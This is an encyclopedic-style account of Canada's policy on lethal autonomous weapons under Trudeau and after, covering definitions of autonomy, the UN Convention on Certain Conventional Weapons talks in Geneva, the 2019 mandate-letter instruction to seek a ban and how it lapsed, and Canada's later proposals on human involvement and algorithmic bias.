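# The Trudeau government on lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

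## Canada's position before the 2019 instruction

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 as lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which campaigners call killer robots. In December 2019, Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister from November 2015 to March 2025, told his foreign minister to work for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. This changed Canada's position. The government had called a ban premature in 2018, and in November 2019 its delegation in Geneva had spoken about these weapons without asking for a ban.

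### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Shapiro, 2019), a Library of Parliament briefing for Canadian parliamentarians, set out three levels of autonomy. With a semi-autonomous system, a human operator authorises the use of force. A supervised system works independently, but an operator oversees it and can stop it at any time. A fully autonomous system has no communication with an operator after launch or activation. Operators can switch some weapons between levels, so the label may describe how they use a weapon as much as the weapon itself.

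Some weapons already on the market come close to the top level of autonomy. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over a set area and attacks any enemy radar it detects, with no human intervention after launch. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can identify a person as a target and issue a warning, but an operator must enter a password before it fires. The Canadian navy's Halifax-class frigates carry the Phalanx, a gun that can engage incoming aircraft automatically.

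Whether any of these is an "autonomous weapon" depends on each government's definition. The US definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the Harpy seems to fit it. Britain's defence ministry reserves the term "fully autonomous" for machines that understand "higher-level intent" and can decide on a course of action without human oversight. France also requires the ability to act beyond the parameters that humans have set. Britain and France could therefore maintain that no such weapon existed. Shapiro found that Canada had no official definition of an autonomous weapon system, only a defence department definition of "autonomous systems" in general, adapted from an American one.

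A treaty banning autonomous weapons under the British definition would cover nothing in anyone's arsenal, while the American definition could extend the ban to weapons that several armies have already bought.

### How the Geneva talks work

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its specific rules are in separate protocols, such as Protocol IV, which prohibits blinding laser weapons. In 2016 the treaty's parties, including Canada, created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the group, according to a United Nations record.

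The Group discusses the subject and makes recommendations to the parties. To produce a treaty, the parties must first agree on a negotiating mandate and then on a text, and each state must then decide whether to join. Decisions in the CCW require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement that a majority wants, as Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out. Six years after Trudeau's instruction, Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada (2025), was still complaining of "procedural blockages" in the CCW.

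States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate a treaty outside it, as Canada did with landmines. In 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched the process that led to the Ottawa Treaty banning them. However, such a treaty binds only the states that choose to join, and the main military powers may well stay out.

### Whether existing law is enough

A legal disagreement underlies the procedural deadlock. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs every weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), must not cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage (proportionality), and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. States must also ensure their weapons are lawful.

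Some governments conclude that no new treaty is necessary because these rules already prohibit using an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with them. They argue that a ban would also remove lawful weapons, some of which may be safer for civilians than the alternatives. The United States argued in a 2018 submission to the Group that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less collateral damage. Shapiro relays a supporting example from the American analyst Paul Scharre. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the commanding officer overruled a computer that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

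Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules depend on a human who makes the judgement and can answer for it. In *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020), Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, argued that current law leaves it unclear who is accountable for a weapon system's decisions. Human Rights Watch went further in 2018, arguing that such weapons are inherently unlawful under the Martens Clause, which invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of conscience to protect people in situations no treaty covers.

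Testing is probably the harder problem for the "existing law" side, whose argument works only if a state can find out beforehand whether a weapon will comply. But no test programme can cover every situation a complex system might meet, as Shapiro noted, and a system that goes wrong may repeat its mistake until someone destroys or reprograms it. A legal review could therefore be inconclusive, and the general rules do not specify how much unpredictability is too much. A treaty could set that limit, for instance by requiring "meaningful human control", which Human Rights Watch explains as technology that is understandable and predictable, operating within limits of space and time. But such a rule might also exclude a weapon that, though unpredictable, killed fewer civilians on average than human soldiers do.

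Both sides can cite precedents. Mines Action Canada (2019), a disarmament group, reminded delegates that a few states had long insisted existing law was enough for cluster munitions, until other states negotiated a ban without them in 2008. Mines Action Canada (2018) had cited the blinding laser protocol, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war and which all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined.

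These examples show that a pre-emptive ban is possible, but autonomy is harder to ban than blinding lasers. It depends mostly on software, the technology keeps changing, and inspectors would struggle to verify what a weapon's code allows it to do. Scharre therefore suggested a smaller step, either a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or an agreed general principle on the role of human judgement in war.

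### Canada's record from 2014 to 2019

In January 2014, before Trudeau took office, the New Democratic MP Hélène Laverdière asked in the Canadian parliament whether National Defence had supported research into fully autonomous weapons and whether it had written rules on their use (openparliament.ca, 2014). Stephen Harper's Conservative government replied in a separate document that the printed debates do not include.

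Canada had been "more an observer than a participant" in the Geneva talks since 2014, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*. That may be slightly unfair to the delegation, which spoke at the Group's August 2018 session, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records. When Canada took a position, it argued that humanitarian law already met the challenge.

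The Trudeau government made its first written commitment in its 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*. In the chapter *A new Canadian approach to defence*, it ended a passage on drones by promising that the armed forces would maintain "appropriate human involvement" in the use of capabilities that can exert lethal force. In the same passage, it acknowledged that drones might become more autonomous and announced plans to buy an armed one for surveillance and precision strikes.

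The government did not define "appropriate". The wording is closer to the US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", than to the campaigners' "meaningful human control". The government could therefore decide later how much the promise constrained the Canadian forces. Internationally, the promise committed Canada only to taking part in policy discussions.

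In October 2017, Canada told the UN General Assembly that the world needed "a deeper understanding" of the issues LAWS raise. In the same speech, Global Affairs Canada's *Thematic Debate Statement on Conventional Weapons* (2017), it called for restricting or banning weapons prone to indiscriminate effects and strongly supported the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Canada belonged to both treaties, so it had twice accepted that a particular weapon needed its own prohibition on top of the general law, but it did not yet apply that reasoning to autonomous weapons.

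On 2 November 2017, eleven days before the Group's session opened in Geneva, five Canadian academics wrote to Trudeau. They were the law professor Ian Kerr and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. In *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), they asked him to announce Canada's support for a ban at the CCW and to commit to working with other states on a new agreement. They wrote that Canada would be the 20th country to take such a stand and would recover the moral leadership it had shown over landmines.

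More than 200 members of the Canadian research community backed the letter when it appeared, and the number of signatories later passed 650. Their support had some influence on a government that had put $125 million into AI research and was proud of the field. The letter called for a ban on weapons that remove meaningful human control over choosing targets and using lethal force, but despite its title, it did not oppose all military uses of AI.

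Mines Action Canada told the Group in April 2018 that, five months later, the signatories had received no reply. Kennedy Stewart, a New Democratic MP from British Columbia, then submitted a written question in the House of Commons. He asked when the prime minister would answer the letter, whether the government was working on a national policy that went beyond "a single sentence" in the defence policy, and whether it would consult Parliament. He also asked what the government was doing to keep Canadian AI out of autonomous weapons, at home and abroad.

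The government tabled its response to Stewart's question on 1 June 2018. The House of Commons of Canada's *Journals No. 306* (2018) list it as Sessional Paper 8555-421-1645 but do not give its contents. The transcript of that day's debates does not give them either, because the House had made the question an "order for return", which means the government files a document instead of having its answer printed. The debates therefore do not show whether Trudeau's government told Stewart anything of substance.

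The government stated its view more clearly in the same week. According to Shapiro, it said a ban would be "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist". Shapiro cites a House of Commons document, Sessional Paper 8530-421-117, dated 30 May 2018. This may be the reply to Stewart, since the subject matches and the dates are two days apart, but this is a guess because the document numbers differ. Shapiro attributes the words to the Government of Canada as a whole, so they cannot be attributed to Trudeau or any one minister.

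The argument that a ban was premature because the technology did not yet exist was weaker than it sounds. Whether it existed depended on the definition, and Canada had none. The blinding laser protocol also showed that states can ban a weapon before anyone deploys it. A better argument for waiting is that negotiators cannot sensibly decide what to prohibit until they know what form the technology will take. France and the Netherlands held roughly this view, and Project Ploughshares' *Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy priority* tentatively grouped Canada with them.

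Canada made its last major statement before Trudeau's instruction at the meeting of CCW parties on 13–15 November 2019. In its *General exchange of views* (2019), Canada called the CCW the appropriate forum for LAWS and supported two more years of work by the Group. It said the legal debate should centre on compliance with humanitarian law, including each state's duty to ensure that its weapons are lawful. It welcomed the formal endorsement of guiding principles from 2018 and urged states to settle two points still in dispute in the Group's report. It did not propose a ban or negotiations towards one.

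The delegation's remarks on explosive weapons in populated areas help to explain its caution about autonomous weapons. It separated questions of compliance with the law from problems "inherent to a type of weapon", and noted that the CCW's past successes had relied on narrow definitions of the weapons to be prohibited. Applied to autonomous weapons, that reasoning favours better compliance with existing rules, at least until states agree on which weapons a ban would cover.

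Other governments had taken firmer positions by then. In October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted 29 that wanted international law to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. China supported a ban on using them but not on developing them. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Australia and Russia opposed attempts to ban them, although some had set limits for themselves. The French defence minister, for example, had said that France would not let a machine free of all human control make life-and-death decisions.

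Canada was in neither camp. *Country Views on Killer Robots*, a March 2020 list from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, names 30 supporters of a prohibition, including Austria, Brazil, China, Mexico and Pakistan, but no member of NATO. To carry out Trudeau's instruction, Canada would have had to break with its closest military allies in a forum where any one of them could veto the result.

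## The 2019 instruction to seek a ban, and how it lapsed

### One line in a long letter

On 13 December 2019 Trudeau instructed his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to advance "international efforts to ban the development and use" of fully autonomous weapons. The one-line instruction appears in the Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (2019), as the fifth of six items under a general instruction to increase Canadian support abroad for democracy, human rights, international law and a free press. It comes between items on resources for bodies such as the International Criminal Court and on Canada's plan on women, peace and security.

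Trudeau apparently saw the ban as a matter of law and values more than of defence. He told Champagne to work with the defence minister on peacekeeping, the Arctic and military deployments, but named no partner for the ban, even though National Defence was the department most likely to object. Project Ploughshares predicted this objection at the time, reasoning that armed forces like weapons that let them fight at machine speed.

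Trudeau also did not set a deadline, choose a forum or define "fully autonomous". Global News' *5 takeaways from Trudeau's 'mandate letters' to his cabinet* (2019) remarked that Champagne's letter did not explain how he was to achieve the ban. Trudeau was more exacting with other ministers that day, giving the innovation minister, for example, two years to cut mobile phone bills by a quarter.

A Canadian prime minister uses a mandate letter to tell a minister what to work on. It has no legal force, and the only penalty for ignoring it is political. Trudeau asked Champagne to deliver his priorities through "established legislative, regulatory and Cabinet processes", so a new law or a change in defence policy would still have needed the agreement of others. The letter did not limit what the Canadian forces could buy or use, nor was it a declaration to other governments. A week later, Shapiro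 noted that Canada had still issued no formal statement supporting a ban. But Trudeau promised in the letter to track the government's commitments and report on them publicly, so it is fair to judge the government by this commitment.

The idea came from the 2019 election campaign, when the Liberal Party of Canada promised in *A Real Plan for the Middle Class* (2019) to take "a leadership role" on the ethical use of new technology by "developing and supporting international protocols" to ban fully autonomous weapons. The CCW's rules on particular weapons are protocols, so the Liberals seemed to be offering to help write one. Trudeau's instruction to Champagne to "advance international efforts" was weaker, since a minister could follow it by giving a speech. At first the pledge had no visible effect on Canada's diplomats, who did not mention a ban when they spoke in Geneva in November 2019,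 about three weeks after the Liberals won the election.

Trudeau signed the letter, but he is not known to have argued for the ban in any speech or interview. He told Champagne that the priorities drew "heavily" on the platform, so he may simply have been passing on a campaign promise.

### What the words would ban

The instruction reads like a request to stop a future weapon. Whether it also covered weapons already on sale depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, is a good test case because its operators choose the area it searches but nobody approves each target.

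The Harpy seems to fit the Library of Parliament's sense of the term, which depends on whether the weapon has contact with an operator after launch. The Library modelled its illustration of a fully autonomous weapon on the Harpy. A ban on weapons of this kind would require Israel to stop developing the Harpy and its buyers to stop using it. According to Shapiro, the buyers include China, India, South Korea and two of Canada's NATO allies, Germany and Turkey. The ban might also cover Brimstone, a British missile with a mode in which it selects and attacks vehicles within a small area. Canada would then be asking friendly governments to give up weapons they owned, as it had with landmines.

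Britain's 2018 definition gives the opposite result because it requires a system to understand "higher-level intent". The Harpy reacts to a radar signal and does not understand what its commander wants to achieve, so it does not meet the definition. A ban on these terms would not have covered the drone or any improved version of it. Britain still opposed a treaty, so even the narrow definition did not guarantee allied support.

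"Development" is also hard to define, because much of the software that would let a weapon choose its own targets has other uses, and it is not obvious when an engineer working on it would be developing a banned weapon. Trudeau also left out possession and sale, which the Ottawa Treaty prohibits for landmines, but the instruction was only one line long and was probably shorthand.

### A briefing note, then silence

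The campaign group Mines Action Canada called the instruction "pretty big news" in January 2020, after years of Canadian "waffling". It thought a ban was achievable in two to three years with enough political will. It wanted Champagne to draw up a strategy with the ministers for defence, innovation, public safety and justice, and it planned to watch for a change in Canada's position at the UN.

Officials did at least start work. The security branch of Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, prepared a memorandum for Champagne titled *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020). The government's register of briefing notes dates it to 12 February and gives a few other details but not the text, so it is unclear what the officials proposed. They marked the memorandum "for information", which suggests that they were not asking the minister for a decision.

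Nine days later, Champagne set out Canada's foreign policy priorities at an event in Montreal. Project Ploughshares reported that he mentioned neither autonomous weapons nor any other disarmament issue, but noted that the omission did not prove he meant to ignore his instructions.

Then the pandemic disrupted the talks, and no foreign minister could have secured a ban in 2020. The Group of Governmental Experts had planned to meet for five days in June and five in August. It met for only one week, from 21 to 25 September, with some delegates in Geneva and others online. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Laura Bruun wrote that arguments about the format largely displaced the discussion of weapons that year. Russia wanted to wait until everyone could meet in person and stayed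 away in September. The November session did not take place.

A minister could still have stated a position, because the September session dealt with the question Trudeau's instruction raised. Australia, Britain and the United States argued that existing law was sufficient. Austria, Chile and Costa Rica wanted to begin negotiating a treaty, while France, Japan and the Netherlands were among those who disagreed. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) counted 56 participating states, 46 of which spoke.

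Canada was apparently not one of the 46. It "remained silent" all week, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. The speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* support this, since they include the campaign group Mines Action Canada but not the Canadian government. The lists show no speakers for one agenda item on 22 September, so they could be missing a short Canadian remark, but a substantial one would probably have left some trace.

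Canada's failure to send anything in writing is harder to excuse. With the meetings in doubt, the Group's chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, had invited states to comment on the eleven Guiding Principles, which the Group had adopted by 2019. They include the principles that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans, not machines, remain responsible for using them. Commenting required no travel and no agreement on how to meet. Bruun counted 23 contributions, from 26 states as well as the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society groups. Canada appears in neither Human Rights Watch's list of contributors nor Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, although Ecuador, Mauritius and Panama all sent comments.

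Project Ploughshares described Canada's conduct in 2020 as an "almost total lack of engagement". It acknowledged the pandemic but pointed out that Germany had still brought governments and experts together online, in April on autonomous weapons and in November on new technology and arms control. It said Canada made no meaningful contribution to either event. During this period, Canada was working on the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a responsible AI initiative that it had launched with France and whose council it chaired in 2020–21. The comparison is a little unfair because the partnership did not face a Russian boycott, but it makes it difficult to blame the pandemic for Canada's lack of a public position, and the evidence for 2020 supports Project Ploughshares' criticism.

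### What Canada meant by human involvement

Marc Garneau replaced Champagne in January 2021. In the Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021), Trudeau gave him six further priorities, including relations with the United States, the response to Covid-19 and the aftermath of Iran's downing of a Ukrainian airliner. None concerned autonomous weapons. However, Trudeau wrote that nothing in the letter "replaces any previous commitments or expectations", and reminded Garneau that he was responsible for the promises of 2019. Seeking a ban was therefore still part of Garneau's job.

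Canada's written position, the undated *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles*, probably dates from the following months. Officials must have written it after Trudeau's instruction, because it repeats the instruction's wording. It does not appear among the 2020 commentaries. It is most likely one of the two untitled Canadian papers that Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists under April to June 2021.

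In the commentary, Canada argued that nobody could use a fully autonomous weapon in compliance with humanitarian law, and said it was "therefore" committed to advancing efforts to ban the development and use of such weapons. It added that these weapons would make responsibility for decisions difficult to trace. Campaigners had been waiting for Canada to take this position, which was a change from 2018, when the government had called a ban premature.

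If humanitarian law already rules out every use of these weapons, as this argument holds, a ban on using them adds little to the law, and Canada could support one without giving up its old view that existing law was enough. A treaty would still settle the matter once for everyone, instead of leaving each government to review its own weapons, and it could stop development before there were any weapons to use. But Canada did not make that case for a treaty. It relied mostly on its own legal reviews, which it cited under one principle after another, although it saw merit in sharing information about such reviews with other states.

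The officials also explained "appropriate human involvement", a phrase the 2017 defence policy used but did not define. They wrote that it covers both human judgement and human control. Their examples cover every stage of a weapon's life, from research, procurement and testing to training, target selection, its release and the review after an attack.

Such a long list leaves it unclear whether the ban would cover the Harpy. People design the drone, test it, choose where to send it and launch it. If that involvement is enough, the Harpy is not fully autonomous and Canada's ban would not cover it. If a person must also select the individual target, the ban would apply. The commentary supports both readings. In one passage, Canada objected to systems that leave "no room" for appropriate human involvement, and in another to systems that remove people from "part of their life cycle". In a 2024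 submission to the UN, the Government of Canada was still proposing that states agree where to draw the line.

The commentary also drew a distinction that may matter more. Canada declared that *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, the Group's subject, "would be less than fully autonomous", and it treated fully autonomous weapons, lethal or not, as a separate category. On this reading, Canada wanted to ban one class of weapon while the Group was discussing another, so it could back a ban in principle and still treat every weapon under discussion in Geneva as something to regulate or permit. The officials also suggested that high levels of autonomy might make attacks more precise, and they asked that the talks not hamper research on autonomous systems, including for military purposes.

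Canada's position on procedure had changed little. It described the CCW as the appropriate forum, almost exactly as it had in November 2019, and wanted more discussion there "before calling for a particular outcome". This is hard to reconcile with a commitment to a ban, which is a particular outcome. The two are compatible if the ban was a distant goal and not something to request from the Group that year. But Trudeau had told his minister to advance the efforts of others, who wanted to start negotiating.

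### A busier year, and a letter without the ban

Canada was no longer silent in 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as a speaker at the August, September and December sessions, including on four of the five days in December. The government therefore did something with the instruction that year, but the lists give only names, without texts, so they don't show whether Canada argued for a ban.

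Canada's choice of partners is more informative. In the spring it submitted a joint paper with Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of these partners had opposed a ban, and Japan had spoken against opening treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch noted that in June Brazil, Chile and Mexico proposed elements for a framework that could lead to a binding treaty, and that six other states, including Costa Rica and the Philippines, submitted their own proposal. Canada joined neither submission. It worked with largely the same allies in 2022, when it joined a proposal for "principles and good practices", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

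The CCW's parties were due to hold a review conference in December 2021, which campaigners widely regarded as the deadline for agreeing to negotiate. Throughout the period leading up to it, Canada's foreign minister was under instructions to advance a ban. Canada's record in 2021 fits the "studied ambiguity" that Craig Martin describes in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). He writes that over the years Canada voiced support for a ban but avoided concrete support for negotiating binding rules.

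On 16 December 2021, after another election, Trudeau sent a mandate letter to his next foreign minister, Mélanie Joly. The text published by the Office of the Prime Minister (2021) contains nothing about autonomous weapons. Trudeau asked Joly to deliver "the following commitments" and did not repeat the assurance he had given Garneau that earlier commitments still stood.

Trudeau is unlikely to have dropped the instruction for lack of space, since Joly's letter is long and includes a cultural diplomacy strategy and a UNESCO convention on the diversity of online content. He also kept several commitments that had appeared near the instruction in 2019, including the sanctions regime for human rights abusers, the plan for a Canadian centre to promote democracy, and the work on women, peace and security. But he dropped the promise of additional resources for the International Criminal Court too,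 so he did not single out the ban. He may have dropped it because officials or allies disliked it, or because nobody in the new government pressed to keep it.

No official explanation has come to light. The omission ended the foreign minister's instruction to seek a ban, but it did not reverse Canada's position, since neither Trudeau nor Joly announced that Canada had stopped supporting one. Canadian diplomats could still endorse a ban in Geneva.

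## Canada in the UN talks from 2022 to 2026

### Two proposals in 2022

In March 2022, three months after Trudeau left the ban out of Joly's mandate letter, Canada joined Australia, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing a code of conduct in Geneva for weapons with autonomous functions. Among other rules, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) would prohibit the use of any weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It would also prohibit designing a weapon to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no human command would be responsible.

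Most of this repeats existing law. The rule on responsibility comes closest to limiting autonomy, but a commander can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target.

The six states wrote that their good practices might matter most for weapons whose operators rely on them to select and engage targets, and have not identified a specific target before activating them. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, fits this description. Canada was therefore proposing good practices for a kind of weapon that Trudeau had arguably asked his foreign minister to ban.

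The practices are sensible. They include testing weapons in realistic conditions, training operators to understand a system's limits, and restricting its targets and the area and time in which it operates. But governments would only "intend to" implement them, "as appropriate", and would share their experience voluntarily, so a state that ignored them would break no new obligation.

Argentina and 22 other states (2022) made a rival proposal for a two-track approach. They wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to commit to prohibiting autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and to agree on limits for the rest. Many of the limits were the same as in the other paper, including those on targets, duration and area. But the 23 states wanted these limits to be international rules, and wrote that voluntary measures were "not a replacement"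 for such rules. They had not drafted a treaty either, only a commitment to work towards rules. The 23 states included two of Canada's NATO allies, Belgium and Luxembourg.

States debated the proposals online in April, after Russia had prevented formal work in March. Acheson (2022) reported the debate in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which favours a treaty. South Korea argued that autonomous weapons could reduce human error and so protect civilians. Australia called the six-state proposal a "realistic deliverable" for that year. Ireland was willing to work on codes of conduct, but only after states had agreed a framework of prohibitions and regulations.

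Panama asked what the good practices would be based on, since the states developing these weapons maintained that the weapons did not yet exist. The question was especially awkward for Canada, because its government had called a ban premature in 2018 on the grounds that the technology did not exist, but by 2022 was offering guidance on how to use it well.

New Zealand was more conciliatory, urging Britain and others not to get stuck on the word "prohibition", because the six states had also included language on preventing the development of unlawful weapons. The two camps disagreed less about the content of the rules than about whether they should be legally binding, and Canada had joined the camp that preferred voluntary measures.

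Canada did little to defend that choice in public. According to Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022), Canada stayed quiet at the April sessions and its diplomats seemed absent for most of the discussion.

The same six states then put forward *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), subtitled "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". This moved closer to the language of a treaty, but draft articles need not become binding, and the subtitle ties the prohibitions to existing law.

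### The 2023 resolution and Canada's reply

At the UN General Assembly in 2022, Canada backed the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), whose signatories saw an urgent need for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". This wording was broad enough to cover both Geneva proposals, so Canada could support both camps at once.

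In 2023 Canada voted for resolution 78/241, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 22 December. By Canada's count, 163 other states supported it. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the challenges lethal autonomous weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force. It did not open negotiations, so the vote is weak evidence of support for a ban.

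In the submission it sent in response in 2024, Canada welcomed the resolution's support for the two-track approach and proposed four principles on which states might agree. The first would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. The others would require an appropriate level of human involvement, up-to-date national policies and a voluntary exchange of information on legal reviews of new weapons.

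Canada's submission defines fully autonomous weapons as those in which "appropriate human involvement is absent" and which therefore break humanitarian law. Under that definition, the prohibition in its version of the two-track approach covers only weapons that are already illegal.

Canada wrote that weapons able to operate without "a degree of human control and accountability" would be unlawful. It accepted that no weapon is perfectly predictable and wanted unpredictability to be "sufficiently low", but did not say how low. Commanders would manage the remaining risk much as they do with conventional weapons. The 23 states had also used predictability as a test in 2022, but to decide which weapons to prohibit.

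Canada was most sceptical about a treaty. It recognised a legally binding instrument as one option, but found it unclear "what gaps in the current international framework" such an instrument would fill. In the same submission, Canada said that states had yet to agree what human involvement the law requires and that they interpret predictability differently. A treaty could settle both questions, which partly answers Canada's doubt.

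Canada's wording on a ban had also softened by 2024. In its earlier commentary on the Guiding Principles, Canada said it was committed to advancing efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. In 2024 it wrote that it was "opposed to such systems" but did not repeat the commitment. The change may not have been deliberate, but it is consistent with the mandate letter no longer including the instruction.

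### Bias and humanitarian law

Canada took the most initiative on algorithmic bias. Software that learns to recognise targets from examples can misjudge people who are poorly represented in those examples, and a military may not notice until the system is in use. In its 2024 submission, Canada called bias in autonomous functions "a primary concern" and thought resolution 78/241 should have gone further on it. It also reported that Indigenous and civil society partners, in a dialogue on its feminist foreign policy, feared autonomous weapons would cause collateral harm to women and children and worsen existing imbalances of power.

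In March 2024 Canada submitted a working paper, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*, with Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2024). UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts ten sponsors, so others probably joined later. According to the introduction to Bode's *Falling under the radar* (2024), the Group's discussion of bias at that session was its most substantive so far. Bode, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, and that technical fixes will not be enough.

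The paper is a real contribution. Four of Canada's five original partners on it (Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and Panama) had backed the rival proposal in 2022, so Canada could evidently work with states that wanted binding rules. But concern about bias can lead a government to seek better data and more testing just as easily as a ban, and the six states had already listed reducing "unintended bias" among their good practices.

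After the six-state papers of 2022 and 2023, Canada continued its work on humanitarian law by joining two more working papers in 2025. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, lists their sponsors but not their titles. Canada submitted one with the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, Poland and the Baltic states, and the other with nine countries, including Germany, Singapore and Sweden but not the United States.

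### Why Canada held back

The one explanation Canada has given in its own name is that it does not see what a treaty would add. Critics have suggested others, and the evidence for them varies widely.

Project Ploughshares thought in 2022 that the position of key allies, above all the United States, could "likely" explain at least part of Canada's ambiguity. It noted that the two countries jointly run the air defence command NORAD, and that NORAD's American commander, General Glen VanHerck, wanted to use new AI capabilities. The joint papers show that Canada and the United States were aligned, but critics have inferred that American influence was the reason. Canada also worked on bias and on one of the 2025 papers without the United States, which is some evidence against that inference. American influence may explain why Canada avoided opposing its ally on a treaty, but it is less likely to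 explain everything Canada did in Geneva.

The concern behind this explanation is interoperability, the ability of Canadian forces to fight alongside allies who use such weapons. A statement on Canadian defence policy, recorded by openparliament.ca, called for "more precise articulation" of Canada's position on this. A ban could make joint operations difficult if an ally did not join it. Canada does not appear to have given this as its reason.

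Project Ploughshares also inferred that National Defence and Global Affairs Canada disagreed, with National Defence "perhaps keener" to keep its options open. The group had earlier argued in *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* that a Canadian position in favour of a ban would need National Defence's full support. A disagreement is plausible, but no published document shows one, and the two ministries have made similar points about human involvement. In March 2026 a National Defence spokesperson told Reevely that human involvement allows people to challenge biased data and hold a decision-maker accountable (*For Canada, the march of the killer robots*, 2026). Global Affairs Canada had already raised concerns about bias and accountability at the UN.

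The evidence that a staff shortage kept Canada from taking a position is weaker. In *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, Project Ploughshares urged Canada to give the subject "more resources and attention". *Running Out of Time for the Desecuritization of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Okello and Niazi 2023), a policy brief funded by National Defence, recommended sending more experts to Geneva. Neither shows that Canada took no position because it lacked staff. A small team might explain an absence from an online meeting, but it cannot explain why Canada co-wrote papers with one group of states and not another.

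National Defence had people to send to the talks by 2026. During the Group's March session that year, the department invited delegates to a briefing with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how states are changing military procurement to adopt AI faster, including in autonomous weapons, and how they could use the same changes to meet their legal obligations (SIPRI 2026). The briefing was about buying military AI responsibly rather than banning any of it, though hosting it does not mean the department agreed with it.

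The last explanation is that a treaty without the major military powers would achieve little. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* concluded from a 2024 session that opposition from India, Israel, Russia and the United States made majority support for a binding instrument irrelevant within the CCW. Campaigners tend to conclude that willing states should negotiate elsewhere, but Canada has concluded that they should not.

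Canada most clearly supported keeping the talks in the Group after Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025. On 12 May, Australia delivered a joint statement for itself, Canada and 19 other countries at informal UN consultations in New York. The United States did not sign it. According to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the 21 states argued that a process outside the Group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They called the Group the best chance of an outcome that every state might accept.

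Canada has a documented preference for a forum that includes the major powers, but it still champions a treaty without them. At the General Assembly that October, Canada (2025) urged states to support the Ottawa Treaty on landmines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. In the same speech it regretted the first withdrawals from the treaty and blamed them on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its threats to its neighbours. The treaty's history shows that willing states can establish a norm on their own, but that some may abandon it when they border a hostile power that never accepted it.

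This argument only supports staying in the CCW. It does not explain why Canada would not ask for negotiations there, which would include the major powers. The two positions are compatible, since Luxembourg backed the 23-state proposal in 2022 and signed the joint statement in 2025.

### The rolling text

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the elements in a working draft known as the rolling text, which he revised as the talks went on. In 2024 Austria, Brazil, Switzerland and other supporters of a treaty objected that the draft left out human rights law and ethics.

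Martin reports that in September 2025 Brazil led 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. By March 2026, more than 70 were ready, over half of the treaty's parties. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, pointed out that some states in Brazil's group supported rules for autonomous weapons despite their declared military interest in them.

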